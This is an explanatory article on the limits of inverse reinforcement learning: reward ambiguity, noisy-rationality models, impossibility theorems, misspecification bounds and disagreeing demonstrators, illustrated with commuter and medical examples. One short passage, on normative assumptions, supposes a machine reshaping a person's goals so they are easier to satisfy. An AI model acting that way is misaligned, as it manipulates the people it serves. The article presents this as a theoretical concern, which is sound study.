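# Limits of learning values from demonstrations when the best behaviour is unknown or disputed

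## What learning values from demonstrations means and what it assumes

In artificial intelligence, learning values from demonstrations means that a system observes what people do and infers what they want. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person took in them, meant as an example of good behaviour. The demonstrator is the person or system whose behaviour is recorded, and counts as an expert only if they have some claim to competence. People use this approach because goals are often easier to show than to write down. In *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of driving, where a programmer would struggle to specify exactly how a car should trade one aim against another but can watch someone drive.

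Economists have long worked on almost the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two literatures. Researchers in both fields infer preferences from sequences of choices, and assume that people choose so as to get as much as they can of whatever they prefer.

The approach works well when competent people agree and come close to the best course of action, as in driving from one place to another. It has problems when nobody knows what is best to do, when competent people want different things, or when finding the best plan for a candidate goal takes too much computation.

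### A decision process without a reward function

The formal setting is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, give the example of a car. The states are its possible locations and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and the transition function is a model of how the car moves.

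A policy, written π, is a rule for which action to take in each state. A reward function R gives a numerical score to states and actions and stands for what someone wants. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V_π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Regret is the value lost by following some policy instead of the best one for the true reward function.

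Suppose a commuter chooses each morning between a motorway and a back road. The motorway takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 60 minutes when there is a jam, so it averages 28. The back road always takes 30. If she loses one point per minute, the motorway has a value of −28 and the back road −30, so taking the back road gives her a regret of 2 points a day. If she also hates being late and loses another 20 points on a 60-minute trip, the motorway's value drops to −32 and the back road becomes the best policy. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so whether it is a mistake depends on her reward function.

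The forward problem is to find the best policy for a given reward function, and the inverse problem is to find the reward functions that would explain a given policy.

### Copying the behaviour or inferring the goal

Imitation, or behavioural cloning, trains a system to predict the demonstrator's action in each state and then take that action, without solving the inverse problem of inferring a goal. This amounts to choosing the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning of language models are imitation in this sense, with the text so far as the state and the next piece of text as the action.

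A copy learns from states that the demonstrator reached, so one mistake can take it to a state the demonstrator never visited, where it is more likely to make another. Sun and van der Schaar give the standard bound, which comes from Ross and colleagues. If the copy errs at a rate ε on the demonstrator's own states, the best available guarantee on its expected mistakes over T steps grows with T²ε. If the demonstrator can also label the states that the copy reaches, the guarantee grows only with Tε. Leaving aside a constant, an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps gives a bound of about one mistake with this extra labelling. Without it, the bound is 100 mistakes, which allows a mistake at every step.

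Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then computes a policy that maximises that reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They justified learning the reward function by calling it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. If the council closes the back road, a copy of the commuter's habit is useless, but a system that has learned how much she values saving time and avoiding being late can plan a new route.

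Economists use inferred preferences in this way. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car ownership by Gillingham and colleagues. Denmark had long taxed new cars heavily, so there was little evidence of what a lower tax would do. The researchers estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what they would do under other taxes. Their model predicted that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide. Denmark had not tried this policy, so the prediction depends on the accuracy of the estimated preferences.

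Learning a reward function might also make it possible to do better than the demonstrator. If IRL could recover what a merely good demonstrator was trying to achieve, a strong planner might achieve it better. Chess supports the claim about the planner. Rawat and Rust recount how programs that play against themselves have overtaken the best human players, but the rules of chess supply the reward (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), so nobody had to infer it from anyone's games. Barnes and colleagues did have to infer a reward for Google Maps. They fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and reported route recommendations 16 to 24 per cent better in quality. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application. It is also a very favourable case, because many travellers know their roads, the map supplies the transitions, and computers are very good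 at finding routes.

The formal guarantees are only that the system will perform about as well as the demonstrator, so a mediocre demonstrator yields a mediocre policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the argument for the case where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the kerb. If a system finds a policy with the same expected totals of those features as the demonstrator's, the two policies have the same value whatever the weights are. This is why Abbeel and Ng could prove that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own reward function, even if it never learns that function.

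### The condition a reward function must meet

Ng and Russell's formulation starts from a demonstrator who behaves optimally. The task is to find a reward function R under which the demonstrated policy π_D has at least as much value as every other policy:

V_π_D(s) ≥ V_π(s), for every policy π and every state s, with both values computed under R.

For a finite set of states, and a reward that depends on the state alone, this becomes a matrix inequality. Let a₁ be the demonstrator's action in each state (relabelling actions where necessary), and let P_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a. The demonstrated policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action a, each entry of

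(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R

is zero or more. The part on the right, (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, is the value of each state if the demonstrator carries on as before. Multiplying it by P_a₁ − P_a compares where the demonstrator's action leads, on average, with where the alternative leads. The reward in the current state drops out because it is the same whichever action follows, a step that Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives from the usual definition of an optimal policy. Since the inequality is linear in R, standard linear programming can find solutions efficiently.

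A great many reward functions can fit the same demonstrations. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy. Neither does what researchers call shaping, as when a commuter gains ten points for joining the motorway and loses them when she leaves it, so that each trip's total stays the same (ignoring discounting). The all-zero reward function also fits any demonstrations, because it makes every policy optimal. It is useless, but easy to spot and rule out. Ng and Russell did so with two rules of thumb. They preferred reward functions that make the demonstrator's action much better than the next best one, and they preferred small rewards that are zero in most states.

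The remaining ambiguity matters more because, as Gleave and Toyer warn, two reward functions can fit the same demonstrations but make different actions optimal in states that the demonstrations never reached. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore work with the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function compatible with the demonstrator's behaviour. By their description, apart from shaping, a feasible reward function may give a penalty of almost any size, including none, to an action that the demonstrator never takes. If a commuter always takes the back road, we can infer that the motorway is no better for her, but not how much worse it is, if at all. A planner may need to know this if the back road closes. More recordings of the same kind do not help because, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress,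 the reward function stays ambiguous even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

### Noisy rationality

Real people do not behave optimally, and under the strict condition a single slip can rule out the true reward function. Most IRL algorithms therefore assume some form of noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better actions more often, with a probability that rises exponentially in the action's value,

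P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a)).

Here Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls β the rationality constant. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person's choices approach the optimal ones. For the commuter who counts only minutes, the back road is 2 points worse than the motorway, so she takes the back road on about 45 per cent of mornings if β is 0.1 and about 12 per cent if β is 1.

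There is a reasonable argument for the formula. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that the formula then gives the maximum-entropy distribution over those choices, which is the one that adds no further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

People's mistakes usually follow patterns, but the formula treats them as random slips that are rarer the worse they are. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that, given the current state, the model's prediction of a person's next action doesn't depend on their earlier actions, and that the model may do badly when someone is far from optimal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that the model also doesn't describe a person who is still finding out what is good.

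Suppose that the commuter cares only about minutes but wrongly believes that jams are common, and so takes the back road twenty mornings in a row. If the reward function counts only minutes and β is 1, the formula gives this run of choices a probability of less than one in a billion billion. Choosing by coin toss would produce it about one time in a million. Adding the penalty for lateness to the reward function raises the probability to about 8 per cent. An algorithm that picks the reward function with the best fit will therefore include the penalty, and so record a false belief as a value.

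### Three assumptions

IRL needs the demonstrator to be close to optimal, or to err in a way that the designer can describe in advance. That description may be the formula above or a suboptimality level, which is an upper bound on how much value the demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. In general, IRL needs a model of the planner, which is the process (rational or not) that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) remark in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of that process would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. They do not expect anyone to build an error-free model, so the practical question is how much error the inference can tolerate. Impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann show that learning the planner and the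 reward function together from behaviour alone does not solve the problem.

Basic IRL also assumes that all the demonstrations serve one reward function, the single R in the condition. If the records come from many people, the algorithm still fits one set of preferences to all of them, so their disagreements about what matters look like noise.

Finally, learning values from demonstrations assumes that we can solve the forward problem, finding the best policy, for any reward function that comes up. The algorithm that The Gradient describes for recorded trajectories guesses the weights of a reward function, finds the best policy for it, compares that policy's value with the demonstrator's, adjusts the weights and repeats. Each pass requires solving a full planning problem, and in the worst case the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of continuous quantities in the state.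 This hardly matters when choosing between two roads, but it matters much more when planning a week of treatment for a very sick patient, and more still when planning a decade of economic policy.

### Unknown optimum and contested optimum

Demonstrations can fail to show the best behaviour for two different reasons. The optimum may be unknown, meaning that people share a goal but nobody knows which policy serves it best. When humans were the best chess players, they all wanted to win and agreed on what counted as winning, yet programs later found stronger play than any human game contained. The optimum may instead be contested, meaning that competent people favour different policies because they value outcomes differently. For example, two members of a transplant committee may agree on every patient's prognosis, but better forecasts will not resolve their disagreement if one wants to give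 the kidney to the person who will live longest with it and the other to the person who has waited longest.

Unknown and disputed best behaviour need different remedies. A clinical trial or a stronger planner can reduce uncertainty about which behaviour is best. If people disagree because their values differ, some way of combining or negotiating those values is needed, and more knowledge may only make the disagreement clearer.

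Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether an action reflects a preference or a mistake. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they like walking. They also imagine a person who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. The person might falsely believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects.

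Two intensive care doctors may respond differently to a patient's falling blood pressure, one by giving more fluid and the other by starting a drug that tightens the blood vessels. They may disagree about which treatment works, or one may be more skilled at a procedure that one of the treatments needs. They may also have different priorities, with one caring most about survival over the next few days and the other about how the patient will live afterwards. The chart lists the doses but usually not the reasons, so an algorithm that learns from it has to assume what the reasons were.

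Several kinds of evidence bear on these assumptions. Theorems can establish what no algorithm could infer from any number of demonstrations, but only for behaviour that fits their premises. In simulations, experimenters write the true reward function and can measure regret exactly, but the simulated demonstrators make only the mistakes they are programmed to make. Experiments with human demonstrators include real human mistakes, but mostly use small tasks. Records of professional decisions show how much competent people differ when the stakes are real, but they don't show what a different decision would have led to, and they seldom separate differences in values from differences in beliefs or skill. Other experiments test whether people can recognise good behaviour they could not have demonstrated, by asking them for comparisons (judgements that one outcome or answer is better than another)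 or having them check a machine's work. Studies of groups that combine or negotiate conflicting values directly address cases where the best behaviour is disputed, but how to measure success in those cases is also partly disputed.

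## Theory: what can be inferred from a demonstrator who may be mistaken

Suppose a treatment works for 60 per cent of patients with some condition. A success is worth 10 points, and the side effects do 4 points of harm whether or not the treatment works. Treating is the right choice, because it brings an average benefit of 6 points and only 4 points of harm. A doctor who wrongly believes the treatment works for only 30 per cent of these patients expects a benefit of 3 points, so she does not treat them. A learner that observes her is given the true success rate and the value of a success, and assumes her beliefs are correct. It can then explain her choice only by inferring that the side effects do more than 6 points of harm. The learner therefore never treats these patients either, and loses an average of 2 points per patient.

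More data does not always help. Suppose the success rate varies between patients and the doctor always believes it is half the true figure. She treats only patients whose true rate is above 80 per cent, because she expects more than 4 points of benefit only for them. A doctor with correct beliefs who put the harm from side effects at 8 points would make the same decisions. After enough patients, a learner that assumes the doctor's beliefs are correct will settle on 8 points of harm and predict her decisions perfectly. But it will withhold treatment from patients with true success rates between 40 and 80 per cent, all of whom should have it.

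### Why accurate prediction is not enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes an idealised version of the problem, which he calls the easy goal inference problem. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considers this problem wide open, and thinks it is very hard even when the person is making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

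The table contains everything there is to learn about the person's behaviour. In most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine do what that person would have done. To do better, the machine must sometimes depart from the table, so it needs a model of which choices were mistakes. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". Predictive accuracy cannot select it, because different error models can predict the same choices. For example, a doctor who halves every success rate and puts the cost at 4 would fill in the table the same way as a doctor with correct beliefs who puts it at 8. A machine should treat many more patients on the first doctor's behalf, because that doctor underestimates how often treatment works.

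Even when two explanations predict different behaviour, the difference may be very small. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts 99 per cent of the person's actions. A model that includes the real goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it could easily score lower.

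Christiano accepts that IRL can work in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He thinks it can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, which have consequences far beyond a simple domain. An observer who knows a driver's destination can recognise a wrong turn by the extra minutes it adds. But if a city builds a ring road and its centre empties, an observer would need to know a great deal about what the planners wanted and expected before calling the road a mistake.

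He also doubts that anyone can write down a good general error model. Human decisions result from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, and he suspects that the best principled answer to what the brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which is not the goal we are looking for. Progress in cognitive science might produce a better answer, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

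### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a precise version of this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume the learner knows the person's policy and the environment perfectly. They model the person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, which maps reward functions to policies and contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

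Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p produces π when given R. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. So no matter how many of the doctor's decisions the learner sees, they are compatible with her wanting her patients to recover, wanting them to suffer, or caring only about the colour of the pills.

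This ambiguity is worse than the one that arises with an optimal demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a learner who watches optimal behaviour in enough different environments could in principle infer the rewards up to harmless differences, such as their scale. When the planner is unknown, no number of environments is guaranteed to help. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this result to Hume's claim that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without some further assumption.

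They also give a bound on how badly a machine might do, which Everitt and colleagues had proved for a related problem. Whatever policy π the machine follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R),

where Reg is regret. In words, some reward function gives the machine at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function, and by the first theorem the observations cannot rule that reward function out. To see why, take any reward function R and its reverse, −R. Under R, the machine's regret is the gap between its own value and the best available value. Under −R, its regret is the gap between its own value and the worst available value, as measured by R. The two gaps add up to the whole distance from worst to best, so at least one of them is half of that distance or more. Choosing the R for which the distance is greatest gives the bound.

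This worst-case statement treats every reward function as plausible. Hardly anyone would seriously believe that the doctor wants her patients to suffer, so the natural response is to rule out strange explanations by preferring simple ones.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

A preference for simplicity gets around theorems of this kind in many other learning problems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. For any policy, they construct three explanations that fit it and are about as simple as an explanation can be.

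One explanation combines an indifferent planner, which returns the observed policy regardless of the reward function, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account, the doctor wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. Another combines a greedy planner, which always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the doctor does and 0 for anything else. She then does everything for its own sake. The last combines an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function, so that everything the doctor does scores −1. On this account, she does things because she hates them.

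These explanations are useless or harmful as guides to what a machine should do. If all rewards are zero, every action is equally good. If the reward is 1 for doing what the doctor does, the machine should copy her, including her mistakes, which is the mimicry that Christiano described. If that reward is −1, the machine should do anything except what she does.

The proof that these explanations are simple has two steps. Any compatible pair already contains the policy, because a short program can apply the planner to the reward function and read off the result. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Going the other way, a short program can build each of the three pairs out of the policy. It follows that

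K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c,

where K is complexity and c is a small constant. A learner that favours simple explanations will therefore rank all three at or near the top.

A similar trick reverses any explanation. For a planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function R as p would treat −R. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same policy as (p, R) and takes only a few extra symbols to describe. Even if the learner somehow found the correct account of the doctor, simplicity would give it almost no reason to prefer that account to one in which she has exactly the opposite goals and always plans as if they were reversed.

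Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A correct planner would have to specify the size and shape of every bias. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and argument sometimes changes their minds. Choosing one account of a person's rationality would therefore require information that the policy does not contain. These arguments for the conjecture are reasonable but qualitative. If the conjecture were false, a preference for simplicity would still not rule out the degenerate pairs or the reversed pair.

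The result depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes a very long program, but the correct pair would then be simplest only because the designer had built the answer into the language. The complexities measured in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to reasonable languages, in which short programs can, for example, apply a planner, find a maximum or reverse a sign. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition.

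Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold if the measure also penalizes long running times. Some people suggested to them that the planner and reward function should be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a learner could meet this requirement by dividing the possible situations into two groups and using the indifferent planner in one and the greedy planner in the other.

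### Normative assumptions

Inferring values from behaviour requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observations of behaviour alone cannot supply them. People must already have such assumptions, because we often judge that someone is acting against their own interests, and other people often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so this agreement must come from something we share beyond a preference for simplicity.

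In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and finishes it on the last one. They ran an IRL algorithm that assumed noisy rationality. After six days of data in which she put the work off, it gave a very high probability that she cared less about finishing than about avoiding the tedium. A second version also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a bias that gives extra weight to immediate downsides, and it never gave this conclusion a high probability. The second version did better because Steinhardt and Evans knew about procrastination and built it into the model.

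It would help to assume that the doctor wants patients to recover and revises her beliefs when she sees good evidence. Christiano's complete table would then be much more informative than a hospital chart, because it includes what she would do after reading a large clinical trial. If she would start to treat after reading it, a false belief was probably holding her back. But the table might also show that she would start to treat after an expensive holiday paid for by the manufacturer. Both entries record a change in behaviour, and we need a normative assumption to count the first as learning and the second as corruption.

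Armstrong and Mindermann formalise a version of this problem in which a machine can change how a person acts. Two accounts fit her later behaviour equally well. She may have been rational throughout, with values that always favoured acting this way after the change, or the machine may have overridden what she wanted. If the new goals are much easier to satisfy than the old ones, a machine that gives even a small probability to the first account may have a reason to change her.

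Knowing how a person reaches a decision could also help reveal their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house, kings over tens. She can lose only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, although he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is almost certainly ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell which goal she had, but only if they knew what each step in her brain stood for.

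### How far a small error can spread

Anyone who supplies a model of the planner will get some of it wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives theorems about how much damage this does. In the paper's set-up, the learner assumes that people turn rewards into behaviour according to a model f, but they actually use a different model g. If the true reward function is R*, the learner sees the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward function R that would produce the same policy under its own model, so that f(R) = g(R*).

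Skalse and Abate measure the distance between R and R* on a scale from 0 to 1. They remove differences that never affect the ranking of policies, such as scale and shaping, and then compare what remains. The distance is 0 when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a learner with an error of 0.5 has done no better than picking a reward function at random. The measure is sensible because a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low regret in the worst case.

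If noisy rationality describes the person exactly, the learner ranks all policies correctly, even if it assumes the wrong value for the rationality constant β. Doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling all the rewards, so an error in β changes only the scale of the inferred reward function.

By contrast, Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee better than 0.5. Suppose the commuter gets 9 points for joining the motorway and loses 10 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, these rewards cancel, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. A learner that assumes 0.9 can therefore add these rewards, or a thousand times these rewards, to any reward function without changing the behaviour it predicts. If her discount factor is really 0.95, the two rewards come to 9 − 9.5 = −0.5, so adding a thousand times as much penalises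 taking the motorway by 500 points.

They prove the same result for errors in the transition probabilities, such as the doctor's false belief about the success rate. Suppose she also adds 7 points for a successful treatment and subtracts 3 for a failed one. At the 30 per cent success rate she believes in, these cancel and don't affect her decisions. At the true rate of 60 per cent, they add 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 3 = 3 points to the value of treating. We therefore cannot tell from her choices for these patients whether she has these extra preferences, even though they matter to a machine that plans with the correct rate.

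Small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead a learner to infer the wrong goals. A noisily rational person who cares very slightly about some goal behaves almost at random, as does one who cares very slightly about the opposite goal. Their policies are nearly identical but their reward functions are a distance of 1 apart, so a learner that slightly misreads one policy can infer the opposite goal. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the rewards has this weakness. Requiring all reward functions to be the same size does not remove it, because shaping terms that have no effect on behaviour can make up most of that size. A learner that estimates a policy from a limited number of recordings will always make some errors in that estimate.

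These are also worst-case results. A model fails the test if even one pair of reward functions is badly matched, but only an unlucky or badly designed learner would choose an explanation with thousands of points of spurious reward. Ng and Russell's preference for small rewards would make a learner less likely to choose some of these explanations. Skalse and Abate agree that narrowing the set of candidate reward functions might avoid some of these problems, but whoever narrows the set has to be sure that it still contains the true reward function.

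### When the error stays proportionate

Two years earlier, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They start with a negative result. When actions can vary continuously, for any set of recorded actions there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. They construct this person by adding a bias in tiny regions around precisely the recorded actions. They think such a coincidence is unlikely in practice.

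Their positive theorem describes the reward function by a list of numbers θ. Let θ* be the true list and θ̃ the inferred one, and let π* and π̃ be the person's true policy and the assumed one. Then

E ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(π* ‖ π̃) ].

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred rewards. On the right, KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged here over the situations the person reaches. So as the model of the person improves, the guarantee on the inferred rewards improves in proportion.

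The theorem has two main conditions. Only one value of θ may fit the person's behaviour best, and the policies must be strongly log-concave in θ, with the constant c measuring how strongly. Roughly, the second condition means that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it cannot become attractive again as the reward rises further. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never cause them to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that this condition can fail even on a grid of nine squares. As the reward parameter rises from 0 to 10, going up is the best move at first, stops being the best between 4 and 6, and then becomes the best again.

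The treatment example satisfies both conditions if the doctor is noisily rational and the only unknown is the cost of side effects, which lies within known limits. If she believes the success rate is 30 per cent but the learner assumes she believes it is 60, the learner infers a cost of 4 + 10 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 7 and wrongly declines to treat. If she believes it is 55 per cent, the learner infers 4.5 and correctly treats. So a better model of her beliefs produces a better inference. But if the learner must also infer how she values success and failure, many combinations fit the same choices, which violates the condition that only one value of θ fits best.

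Hong and colleagues also bound the right-hand side for particular mistakes. If the person has false beliefs about the transition probabilities, the average KL is at most

2|A| · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward and Δ is the greatest total error in the believed probabilities for any action. They give a similar bound for a person with the wrong discount factor. The guarantee is proportional to the mistake, but the multiplier can be very large. With two actions, a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a total error of 0.1, the bound is 40. A policy could satisfy that and still always take an action to which the model gives a probability of less than one in a million billion.

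Skalse and Abate object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling every reward can move θ a long way without changing which behaviour is best, while a reward function with very small values is close to its negative, even though the two reward opposite behaviour. They add that real problems seldom have a unique best fit, and that it is unclear how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues concede part of this. They set aside the ambiguity of reward functions to simplify the analysis, and they warn that anyone relying on the bound when log-concavity fails could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it. They also tested whether natural human biases keep the error small.

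The two sets of theorems are compatible. Error stays proportionate when the designer already knows the form of the reward function and has to estimate only a few parameters, which is roughly the case in route planning but not in city planning.

### Bounding the cost of mistakes instead of modelling them

Another approach avoids describing how people go wrong and asks only how much their mistakes cost. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, take recordings from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared suboptimality level ε. For each demonstrator they keep every reward function under which that person loses no more than ε compared with the best policy, and then they intersect the resulting sets. A reward function r survives if there is a list of numbers v, one for each state, such that

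(1 − γ)μ₀ᵀv − rᵀdₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k, and Mᵀv ≥ r.

Here dₖ records how often demonstrator k takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, so rᵀdₖ is the demonstrator's value. The distribution of starting states is μ₀. The condition Mᵀv ≥ r means that, for every state and action, v(s) is at least the immediate reward plus γ times the expected v of the next state. This makes v at least as large as the best achievable value. The first inequality then limits the gap between the best value and the demonstrator's value to εₖ. Both conditions are linear in r and v, so linear programming works too.

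The method can identify how much harm a treatment's side effects do, even when it learns from two doctors who are both mistaken. Suppose a clinic sees equal numbers of two kinds of patient, and the treatment succeeds 60 per cent of the time for one kind and 30 per cent for the other. If a success is worth 10 points and the side effects do 4 points of harm, the right policy is to treat only the patients with the higher success rate. Dr Adams treats nobody, and Dr Brown treats everybody. For each pair of patients, one of each kind, Adams loses an average of 2 points compared with the right policy, and Brown loses 1. Suppose someone declares exactly these losses as the upper limits for the two doctors. Adams's limit then rules out any harm below 4 points, because at 3.5, for example, she would lose 2.5. Brown's limit rules out any harm above 4 points, because at 5, for example, he would lose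 2. Only the true value remains, and the method needs no account of why the doctors go wrong.

Kim and colleagues prove two general guarantees of this kind. Both assume that no declared level is so low that it excludes a correct reward function. In both, the remaining error is the greatest loss that the truly optimal policy would suffer under any reward function still in the set. Kim and colleagues also rescale every reward function to be non-negative and sum to 1, a step the clinic example leaves out.

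Under one guarantee, the remaining error is at most the distance between any weighted average of the demonstrators' behaviour and the optimal behaviour, plus the same weighted average of their declared levels. The error is therefore small even if each demonstrator goes wrong in a different way, provided that some weighted average of their behaviour is close to optimal and their declared levels are low.

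The other guarantee does not require any demonstrator to be close to optimal, and the two doctors are an example of it. The demonstrators must together rule out every seriously wrong reward function, meaning any candidate that would make the optimal policy lose more than some amount δ. For each such candidate, there must be a correct reward function and a demonstrator that meet two conditions. The demonstrator's loss under the correct function must be within δ of the declared level, and switching from the correct function to the candidate must raise the value of the optimal policy by more than it raises the value of the demonstrator's policy. If these conditions hold, the remaining error is at most δ, and a finite number of demonstrators can be enough to meet them.

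Kim and colleagues also construct data for which their first bound is arbitrarily small, while methods based on noisy rationality or on ranking the demonstrators remain wrong by a fixed amount. Their own method still leaves some ambiguity, because a reward function that gives everything the same score always satisfies the constraints, as the all-zero reward function does in basic IRL. Among the reward functions that satisfy the constraints, they choose the one that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be poor.

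But someone has to supply valid suboptimality levels. To know that Adams loses exactly 2 points, you would need to know the cost of side effects, which is what the method is supposed to find out. If someone declared 1 for Adams and 2 for Brown, the constraints would give a cost of exactly 5, without any sign that this is wrong. A learner that accepted this cost would refuse treatment to a patient with a 45 per cent chance of success, who should be treated. If someone declared 1 for both doctors, no cost would satisfy both constraints, which would at least reveal a mistake. But the mistake shows up only because the value of a success is fixed at 10. When the whole reward function is unknown, there is always one that fits the declared levels, because a reward function that scores everything the same satisfies any levels. Generous levels are safer, but they leave a wider range of possible costs,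 and the guarantee that doesn't require near-optimal demonstrators depends on levels with little slack.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these suboptimality levels may be unavailable. They suggest starting with mild values and tightening them while monitoring performance and constraint violations. This is sensible when someone can recognise good performance, but when the optimum is unknown, a suboptimality level is the distance to a policy that nobody has seen. Before strong programs existed, chess masters could tell who among them was better, but not how far the best of them was from perfect play.

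Like basic IRL, the method requires all demonstrators to share one reward function. If Adams's true penalty for side effects is 7 and Brown's is 2, both doctors are acting optimally under their own reward functions. Declaring a level of 2 for each of them would produce an estimated penalty between 4 and 5, which neither doctor believes is right.

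## Theory: what can be inferred from experts who disagree

Suppose a hospital has records of many patients with the same diagnosis. Its doctors operated on half of them and gave the other half a drug. They could also have combined a smaller operation with a lower dose, but nobody did. The hospital hopes to learn one standard treatment from these records.

At least four things could have produced this split. The doctors may have made random errors. Perhaps they all wanted their patients to live as long as possible, which the operation achieves, but the evidence was so confusing that they chose the drug by mistake half the time. They may have differed in skill, so that those without surgical training rightly avoided operating. They may have faced different circumstances or had different information, such as unrecorded results from a bedside test that showed which patients were too frail for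 surgery. Or they may have had different values, with some caring mostly about survival and others mostly about comfort.

If the doctors made random errors, the hospital should operate on everyone. If they differed in skill, it should send patients to the trained surgeons, and if they relied on an unrecorded test, it should start recording the test. None of these changes would help if the doctors had different values. The pooled records show the same even split in all four cases, and more records of the same kind would only confirm the split.

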